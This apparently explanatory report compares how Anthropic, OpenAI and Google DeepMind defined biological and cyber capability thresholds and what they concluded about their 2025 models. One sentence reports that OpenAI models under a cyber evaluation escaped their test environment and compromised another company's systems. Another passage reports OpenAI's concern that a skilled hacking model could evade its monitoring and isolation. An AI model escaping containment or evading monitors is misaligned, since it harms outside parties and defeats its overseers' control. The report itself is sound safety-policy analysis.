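# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2025 about their models' biological and cyber capabilities

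## The claim that cyber overtook biology, and the companies' safety frameworks

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published formal judgements on how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Each company judged its models under a safety framework it had written, which defines levels of dangerous ability in advance, called capability thresholds, and ties stronger safeguards to them. Biology usually falls under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and is the main concern in that category.

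In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied their safety framework's safeguards for biology to a model, but neither did so for cyber. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with the measures against misuse aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI warned in June that its coming models would reach the "High" level of biological capability in its framework, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating.

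Yet both companies ended the year warning about cyber risks. In December OpenAI said its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). On 17 December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, "We have reached an inflection point in cybersecurity" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). On 27 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that models were "beginning to find critical vulnerabilities" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*).

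### Who holds the claim, and who disputes it

None of those December statements ranks cyber above biology. Graham's team tests for both, and he spoke about cyber at a hearing on cybersecurity. The explicit comparison came in 2026, after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in software that power grids, banks and hospitals rely on. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has a section headed "AI cyber capabilities came first" and another arguing that biological capabilities are catching up. SecureBio builds biological tests and wants governments to require more of them, so it has a reason to present cyber as a precedent for biology.

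The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that cyber threats "are being realized faster than other domains" for two reasons. A cyber operation happens entirely on computers, where a model can act directly, and AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as writing code. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and a laboratory, which a model cannot supply.

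Other statements from 2026 show how much attention had moved to cyber, though they don't compare it with biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies or their parents belong, had written several reports on safety frameworks in general. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was its first on a single area of risk. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyber attack and defence within months rather than years, Computer Weekly reported.

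Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can be cited both for and against the claim that cyber overtook biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". He acknowledged in the same essay that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, on a large scale and for state espionage, while no biological equivalent had. He still put biology first, arguing that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders may be able to keep pace with attackers in cyber. A pathogen, by contrast, spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations. He also bet that biological attacks would not follow immediately once they became widely possible. Later in 2026, after Mythos, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risks had arrived and that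 "biological risks may soon follow".

Others share his view. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its writers asked almost every AI leader they met in private which AI risk worried them most, and almost all named a killer pathogen. It added that this scenario was not likely. The question invites people to weigh how bad an outcome would be as well as how soon it might come, so the answers reveal little about timing.

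Amodei's position is consistent because cyber could be the more imminent danger while biology remained the more severe one.

Others doubted that serious AI cyber danger was near. Transformer reported their views in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, which followed Anthropic's August 2025 report on criminals misusing Claude. John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI said that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of harm, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. He also thought that breaking into critical infrastructure required acting independently for long periods in unfamiliar systems, which set "a very high capability bar". The security technologist Bruce Schneier said the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself were "not zero, but they're not great".

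Later events weakened the argument about capability. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Halstead's argument about damage could still hold, since a model can become much better at hacking without any single attack costing more than NotPetya did. In biology, by contrast, no AI-enabled attack has occurred, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as the reason informed people still disagree on how worried to be.

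### Three things "overtook" could mean

People who say that cyber overtook biology may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One version of the claim is that **models crossed the cyber threshold first**. Anthropic's and OpenAI's formal rulings in 2025 appear to contradict this, because biology was the field where safeguards took effect. But the order depends on where each company set its thresholds. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, so no Claude model could cross one. SecureBio meant the point at which a model becomes dangerous in real operations, which it said came with Mythos. A company can hold that its models reached its own biological threshold in 2025 and also agree with SecureBio about 2026.

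Another claim is that **models were approaching the cyber threshold faster**. The evidence is test scores over time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In such an exercise, the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string. Graham said in his written testimony that models had largely failed basic cyber tasks two years earlier, managed them reliably a year later, and began to beat humans in some competitions in 2025.

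That steep rise does not settle whether cyber overtook biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in both fields. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to the first expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, in 2025. In chemistry and biology, models already outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Part of cyber's faster rise may reflect a lower starting point. The two sets of scores also use different units, so comparing a forty-point gain on a hacking exercise with a gain on a virology test cannot show which field is closer to danger.

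The remaining claim is that **cyber harm was already happening**. It rests on incidents, so it can be true even if no model has crossed any threshold. The International AI Safety Report is useful here because it covers both fields and comes from outside the companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduced findings from the report. The one on biology is that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. The one on cyber is that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real operations.

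That contrast is strong evidence about harm but weak evidence about capability. Cyberattacks were common long before AI, and a criminal who saves a few hours with a chatbot already counts as a case. Biological attacks are extremely rare with or without AI, so even if a model gave a great deal of help with biology, years could pass without a reported case.

### How the frameworks work

All three frameworks follow the same general sequence. Each company writes down its thresholds, tests its models against them during development and before release, adds safeguards when a model has or may have reached a threshold, and leaves the decision to named people inside the company.

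Most of the misuse thresholds depend on *uplift*, how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with what that person could do without it. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it said the new protections were meant to block extended help through a whole weapons process, beyond what was possible without a language model. They were not meant to stop Claude from giving the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, because anyone can look that up. Uplift also depends on who receives it. CSIS compares an attacker's existing skills, money and equipment to the rungs of a ladder, with AI adding some of the missing ones. The same model may give a trained virologist enough help to succeed but not a novice.

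**Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** is the oldest of the three. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version in September of that year, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 took effect in March and May 2025. The policy pairs its thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard covers misuse by people who use the model. At ASL-3, it includes classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous CBRN content. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run it without safeguards. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls at ASL-3, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. These controls protect Anthropic's own computers from hackers but don't stop a customer from using Claude to hack someone else.

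Version 2.2 also narrowed the security standard shortly before Anthropic first applied it. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, where previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold.

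Anthropic has to apply the higher standard when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 fell under the second condition. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, and it reserved the right to relax the protections if further testing showed that it did not. This is *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the company cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI did the same for cyber in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its Astra model. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A precautionary classification reflects the limits of the company's tests as much as the model's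 abilities, so the date when a company applies a safeguard is not necessarily the date when the model crossed the threshold.

**OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** dates from December 2023. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company makes these decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards, then advises the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process. The outcome may be a delay, a limit on who can use the model, or the removal of certain features. OpenAI runs some tests while a model is still in training. It also acknowledges that its biological assessments rest on "hard-to-test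 assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published in February, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. It also places an alert threshold below each CCL. The company sets this threshold so that a model will trigger an alert if it might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. During testing, evaluators give the model extra tools and software to approximate what outsiders could build with it later.

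A model can reach an alert threshold without reaching the CCL. After an alert, Google DeepMind must work out how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. The plan can range from further testing to a halt in development. If the model reaches a misuse CCL, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards are adequate, and a governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The September 2025 version of the framework kept this structure, added a CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments.

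The three companies' announcements mean different things. Anthropic's "ASL-3" refers to a set of protections, OpenAI's "High" refers to a level of ability, and a Google DeepMind alert warns that a model may be close to a capability level.

The companies publish most of these judgements in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Google calls its reports model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports. These reports are the main public record of what each company tested and concluded. The company that wants to release the model also writes the report, chooses most of the tests and decides which details are too sensitive to publish.

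## How each company defined dangerous biological and cyber capability

Each company set its lowest biological threshold at models that could help someone with little training or money cause biological harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their lowest cyber thresholds at models that could enable automated or high-impact attacks, while Anthropic set no cyber threshold. A model equally capable in both areas could therefore reach the biological threshold first.

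The definitions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and two editions of Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind (2025) published one set of definitions in February and replaced it in September with version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | Biology (or CBRN) | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", beyond what 2021's tools offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
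| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved | Finds and builds working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
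| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Significantly assists "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Uplift level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more". Autonomy level: drastically cuts the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security |
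| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources, in attack scenarios the company has chosen, enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons. CBRN-4: substantially uplifts the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes | No threshold, only "ongoing assessment" |

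### OpenAI: help for novices in biology, automation in cyber

OpenAI defined severe harm in both fields as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set thresholds only where it saw a plausible route to harm on that scale. The danger also had to be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

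A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it helps someone with a basic relevant technical background more than unlimited access to 2021's tools would, and enables that person to create a known threat. Designing a new threat falls under Critical. OpenAI's concern at High was that terrorists would attack more often with familiar agents. The same threshold covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them for the whole category because it considers biological weapons potentially more severe. When OpenAI restated the threshold in June, it described the people being helped as novices with "basic relevant training" and left out the 2021 baseline.

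OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability depends on how much human work the model removes, and it doesn't specify an attacker. OpenAI feared that automation would multiply the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also feared that a model that could hack well and work alone for long periods might get past the monitoring and isolation OpenAI uses to control it. For High cyber capability, but not High biological capability, OpenAI therefore calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own, before using the model widely inside the company.

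OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November, shows that the company interpreted the cyber definition strictly. OpenAI had studied past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm by either of the two listed routes, and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. A model had to excel at tests of all three before OpenAI would consider it High, but this was not sufficient, because the tests were easier than real attacks on defended networks. OpenAI would not rate a model High if it showed a pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones. The biological definition does not require this consistency, and a model that is sometimes wrong can still give a novice meaningful help.

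OpenAI also placed full automation at different levels in the two fields. It classed a model that carries out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably hardened target as High, and one that runs the whole production of a biological threat as Critical.

On 10 December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described High cyber capability differently. A model would now qualify in either of two ways. It could write zero-day exploits that let an attacker break into a strongly protected system from a distance, or it could "meaningfully assist" people who were carrying out a complex, stealthy break-in at a company or industrial site to cause effects in the real world. Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

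The second route makes the cyber definition more like the biology one, because the model only has to assist an attack, not automate it. But the targets are harder to attack. A model that guided a skilled team through a stealthy break-in at a power plant would count under the December wording but might not under April's. April's wording would also cover a model that automated thousands of ordinary attacks on moderately protected companies, which December's might exclude.

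OpenAI presented the December wording as an explanation of High, not as an amendment to its framework. Three weeks earlier, according to the system card, the company's Safety Advisory Group had recommended exploring whether to evaluate avenues to cyber harm beyond the two in the framework. OpenAI did not say whether the new wording was a response to that recommendation.

### Google DeepMind: from a tenfold cost cut to expected harm

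In Google DeepMind's February definitions, the CBRN level concerned a low-resourced actor who gets help with laboratory procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The cyber uplift level instead concerned "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attacking critical businesses, national government bodies and infrastructure. To reach it, a model would have to cut the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000 or less.

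That tenfold cut in cost was the only number in any of these biological or cyber definitions. There is no way to convert it into the measure used for the CBRN level, which was a person's ability to cause mass casualties. In both fields, the company compared attackers who had the model with attackers who had no generative AI.

Google DeepMind's February framework also had a lower cyber level, for autonomy. It covered making it cheap to attack organisations with weak security, for example by fully automating the attacks. The company acknowledged that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but said that automation would make the attacks possible at scale.

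In September Google DeepMind removed the autonomy level and the tenfold figure from its cyber definitions. In biology it widened the description of the attacker from "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced" and removed the reference to a mass-casualty event. Both definitions now depended on additional expected harm at severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Under the new wording, Gemini 3 Pro still triggered the cyber alert but not the CBRN alert, which an earlier model had triggered.

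Google DeepMind defined its cyber and CBRN levels with the same phrase but based the estimates behind them on very different evidence. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both. For cyber, the company studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. For CBRN, the company drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement, and called the resulting estimates "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

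The phrase is also ambiguous, because Google DeepMind did not say whether the damage from an attack has to be severe or the expected harm, which is that damage multiplied by the attack's probability. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. The attack would be severe, but the model would have added only ten expected deaths a year. Version 3.0 also doesn't put a number on "severe scale". Outsiders could at least argue about whether a model had cut costs tenfold. They have much less to check the new definition against, particularly in biology, where the company keeps the details of its scenarios private to prevent misuse.

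### Anthropic: two CBRN thresholds and none for cyber

CBRN-3 concerns roughly the same kind of attacker as OpenAI's High level in biology, but uses a later baseline. Anthropic compares what people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but start without specialised expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that "this comparison is hard to make in practice". It also keeps a confidential list of the CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

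The policy defines this threshold in two ways. In the main text, the model must help people create or obtain weapons and also help deploy them. In the appendix, which Anthropic presents as the full definition, help with any one of "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them is enough, so a model could meet the threshold by helping with production alone.

Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns states rather than individuals, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 31 March 2025. A model would reach it if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet specified.

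Anthropic listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability that needed significant investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but it did not set a formal threshold for it. It described the capability as being able to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and document any notable results.

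Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model that reached CBRN-3. Although its description of cyber capability resembles a threshold, no cyber result required more than further assessment. Anthropic kept the option of applying ASL-3 protections. It said it might set a cyber threshold in a later version of its policy, or might find by then that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, perhaps because defenders could use the same abilities.

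Anthropic introduced formal tiers for cyber capability in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework was a response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which from 1 January 2026 required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It covers cyber offence as well as CBRN, and Anthropic uses its tiers to evaluate models. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained the company's voluntary policy. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which compares developers' cyber definitions, Anthropic did not explicitly link its cyber tiers to thresholds.

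### One hypothetical model under all three frameworks

Suppose a model can raise a beginner to the level of a trained graduate in both microbiology and hacking. The beginner has a basic technical education but has never worked in a laboratory or broken into a network. The model only gives advice, and the beginner does the work.

Suppose also that a trained graduate with money and time could make a known biological weapon, and could break into a poorly protected company but not a well-defended one. The biological part is a large assumption, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) notes that producing biological threats in the real world is prone to failure and requires restricted materials and specialised skills.

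**OpenAI** would rate the model High in biology, because a novice can now create a known threat. It would not rate it Critical, since the threat isn't new and a human does the laboratory work. In cyber the model would fall short of High, because it automates nothing and a graduate's skills are well below the three skills that OpenAI found in past severe incidents. Someone could still argue for High, because the word "including" in the definition could allow a shortage of trained hackers to count as a bottleneck. The model would also fall short of High under the December wording, because breaking into a poorly protected company is not a complex, stealthy intrusion.

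Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a precaution, even if it was unsure whether the graduate could finish the weapon. The model would not meet the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capability to apply.

Under the February definitions, Google DeepMind would probably find that the model had reached its CBRN level. The model would clearly not reach the cyber uplift level, because groups that attack national infrastructure already have people more skilled than a new graduate, and replacing one of them would not cut costs tenfold. It would probably not reach the autonomy level either, since the person still has to run each attack. Under the September definitions, whether it reached the CBRN level would depend on the company's private scenarios and estimates, but it would almost certainly still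 not reach the cyber level.

The model therefore meets the biological threshold but not the cyber one, even though it gives the same amount of help in both fields. These results would be reversed if the cyber threshold were "meaningful help to novices in carrying out known kinds of attack" and the biological threshold were "automating production from start to finish".

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* includes a definition from Amazon that shows how much higher one threshold can be than another. To reach Amazon's critical cyber threshold, a model must enable someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The hypothetical model, which gives a beginner a graduate's skills, would bring that person only to roughly the level at which Amazon's definition starts.

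The thresholds also differ in how close they are to actual harm. A model rated High in cyber may be able to carry out an attack itself, while a novice using a model rated High in biology still has to do the laboratory work. A severe cyberattack could therefore come first even if a company flagged biology a year before cyber.

### Whether the bars should differ

The pattern extends beyond these three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the thresholds of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its biological threshold includes enabling someone with only introductory experience to develop a weapon, and its cyber threshold is automating powerful offensive operations that could cause critical damage.

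The best reason for defining the biological and cyber thresholds differently is the severity of the harm. A novice with a known pathogen could conceivably kill thousands of people, which is the point at which OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins. A novice repeating familiar cyberattacks would do far less damage. Even NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. To track harm on the same scale, a cyber threshold has to be set above ordinary hacking.

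The companies also expected defence to be easier in cyber. Anthropic justified CBRN-3 partly by saying there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Google DeepMind said that some CBRN threats were difficult to defend against, while automated defence and society's ability to adapt could help in cyber. It still recommended the same level of security against model theft in both fields.

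A further reason not to set the cyber threshold at help for novices is that people with little skill could already attack weakly protected organisations, so the danger it identified would largely not be new. Such a threshold could also restrict many legitimate users. OpenAI noted that defensive and offensive work often look very similar. Waiting for evidence of misuse is also more tolerable in cyber than in biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April version, argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own systems. The commentary applies this argument to both fields, but it is more convincing for cyber, where small attacks are frequent. In biology the first noticeable event might be a disaster, and OpenAI said it was not acceptable to wait for one before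 deciding on safeguards.

The main objection to OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability comes from the same commentary, which calls it vague and points out that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. A criminal group whose members each work five times faster is much more dangerous, even if a person still directs every step. OpenAI's December wording partly addresses this objection, but only for complex intrusions.

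Existing misuse can also justify a lower threshold. Many people already want to carry out cyberattacks and know how to profit from them, so a small improvement spreads quickly. If a model helped 100,000 criminals steal an extra $10,000 each, losses would rise by $1 billion. That is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and a definition built around high-impact attacks could miss it. The argument from defence is a forecast. In February Google DeepMind wrote only that cyber defence "may improve", which is little reassurance for an organisation that is slow to fix its software.

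The severity of biological harm justifies stronger protections at an earlier stage, but it doesn't justify leaving the earlier stages of cyber capability without a formal marker. Anthropic's policy had no such marker throughout 2025, and Google DeepMind's had none after the company removed the autonomy level. A company could add a lower cyber level with lighter obligations and keep its severe-harm threshold where it is. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower level for CBRN in April 2026, but not for cyber. This "tracked" level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

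## What each company formally concluded in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that the company judged might have reached its biological threshold, though none had confirmed that it had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind concluded that every model in the table was below their cyber thresholds, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

| Model | Date (2025) | Biology or CBRN | Cyber |
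|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | ASL-3 as a precaution; CBRN-3 neither confirmed nor ruled out; ASL-4 ruled out | No threshold |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | ASL-2; need for ASL-3 ruled out | No threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | ASL-3 as a precaution; below ASL-4 | No threshold; some tests run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | ASL-3 | No threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | ASL-3; CBRN-4 not crossed, with less confidence than before | No threshold; no catastrophic capability found |
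| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Treated as High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August | Treated as High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December | Treated as High | Below High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before August | No alert | Alert reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Alert reached; CCL not ruled out at release, later found not reached | Alert reached; CCL not reached |
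| Gemini 3 Pro | November | No alert, under a revised framework | Alert reached; CCL not reached |

### Anthropic: a precaution planned in advance

Anthropic decided to use its ASL-3 protections before it knew how capable Claude Opus 4 would be. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had released its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the weaker ASL-2 protections because the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. It therefore chose to release its next leading model under ASL-3 even if it had not determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the protections in place before any model required them, and to start improving them.

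The test results then supported the plan. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the CBRN tasks, and several outside experts who probed it for dangerous abilities reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tested. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it. Anthropic had considered up to 2.8 times acceptable, but it wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that the result was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

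Anthropic did not extend the precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. Participants in the trial gained less from Sonnet 4, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

22 May is the date when Anthropic had both protections ready and a model close enough to the threshold to justify using them. Because Anthropic had made its plan before it tested Opus 4, that date is a poor estimate of when Claude became dangerous in biology. Anthropic also pointed out that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model approaches it.

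Anthropic kept the precaution for Claude Opus 4.1 in August without repeating the full assessment. Its policy called for a new assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, judged by automated tests in risky areas, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. The company ran automated tests anyway, without human trials or expert probing, and found that the model remained below the ASL-4 thresholds. This conclusion adds little independent evidence because it rests mostly on Opus 4.1's similarity to Opus 4.

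In September Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, as it later confirmed. The commentary *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* notes that the same rules applied as for Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly the use of classifiers to monitor conversations. The Sonnet line had moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 in about four months. Anthropic's policy requires it to rule out the need for ASL-4 before releasing any model under ASL-3, so the release implied that it had done so for Sonnet 4.5.

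That judgement had become harder by November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 concludes that the model did not cross CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but the company wrote that ruling this out was "less clear" than it would like. In a trial with PhD-level experts, Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just under the twofold increase Anthropic had set in advance as an important warning sign. The experts' plans still contained critical errors that would have made the plans fail.

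Some of the doubt came from the threshold itself. To judge whether a model could raise a second-tier state programme to the level of a first-tier one, Anthropic would need to know what separates the two, and much of that information is restricted. Anthropic also wrote in the same card that current models are "significantly far away" from CBRN-4, repeating what it had written about Opus 4 in May. That is hard to reconcile with the passage about growing doubt, which deals specifically with Opus 4.5 and is therefore the better guide to what Anthropic believed in November.

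In May, Anthropic applied the stronger ASL-3 protections after a trial score fell slightly short of its mark. In November, another score fell slightly short, but Anthropic did not move to ASL-4. These decisions need not conflict, because the two trials measured different things and Anthropic described the November mark as highly conservative. Precaution was also much easier in May, because ASL-3 was ready to use, whereas Anthropic's policy had not yet specified what ASL-4 would require. Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

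Anthropic made no formal ruling on cyber for any of these models. The Opus 4.1 addendum refers to confirming that the model was below ASL-4 thresholds in cyber as well as CBRN, even though Anthropic's policy had no such thresholds for cyber. By November Anthropic had dropped the ASL labels, which it said it had attached "for convenience" to two cyber threat models: unskilled attackers carrying out attacks on a larger scale, and poorly resourced states operating like the most advanced hacking groups.

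Anthropic said its policy concerned catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had not committed to a cyber threshold because no past cyberattack had reached that scale and it was highly uncertain whether one was likely to. It found that Opus 4.5 did not have "catastrophically risky" cyber capabilities, but wrote that such capabilities were advancing quickly and that it might have to reconsider its approach.

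This reason is about how much damage an attack can do, so it would apply equally to a model with much greater hacking skill. The lack of a cyber ruling is therefore not evidence that Claude was weak at hacking, or that its cyber capabilities were further from being dangerous than its biological ones.

### OpenAI: small gains that add up

OpenAI gave a different argument for precaution when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway, because earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of that rating and this one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together take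 a model across the threshold.

OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so it counts the total gain since then. Comparing each model only with the one before could hide that gain. If five models in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, a company making that comparison would see five minor improvements and might never add safeguards, even though the chance would have risen by ten points in total.

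But the argument cannot be used to locate the threshold, because it would have supported a High rating for the previous model or the next one almost equally well. The rating for ChatGPT agent therefore depended on OpenAI's judgement that its models were already very close to the threshold, and outsiders could not check that judgement from the size of the latest gain.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cyber. The model performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on hacking exercises and in simulated networks. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biological and cyber ratings as ChatGPT agent.

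By November, OpenAI's models' cyber scores had risen steeply, but its Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria for High in cyber, which included excelling at all three skills behind past severe attacks. In December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it also rated High in biology and below High in cyber.

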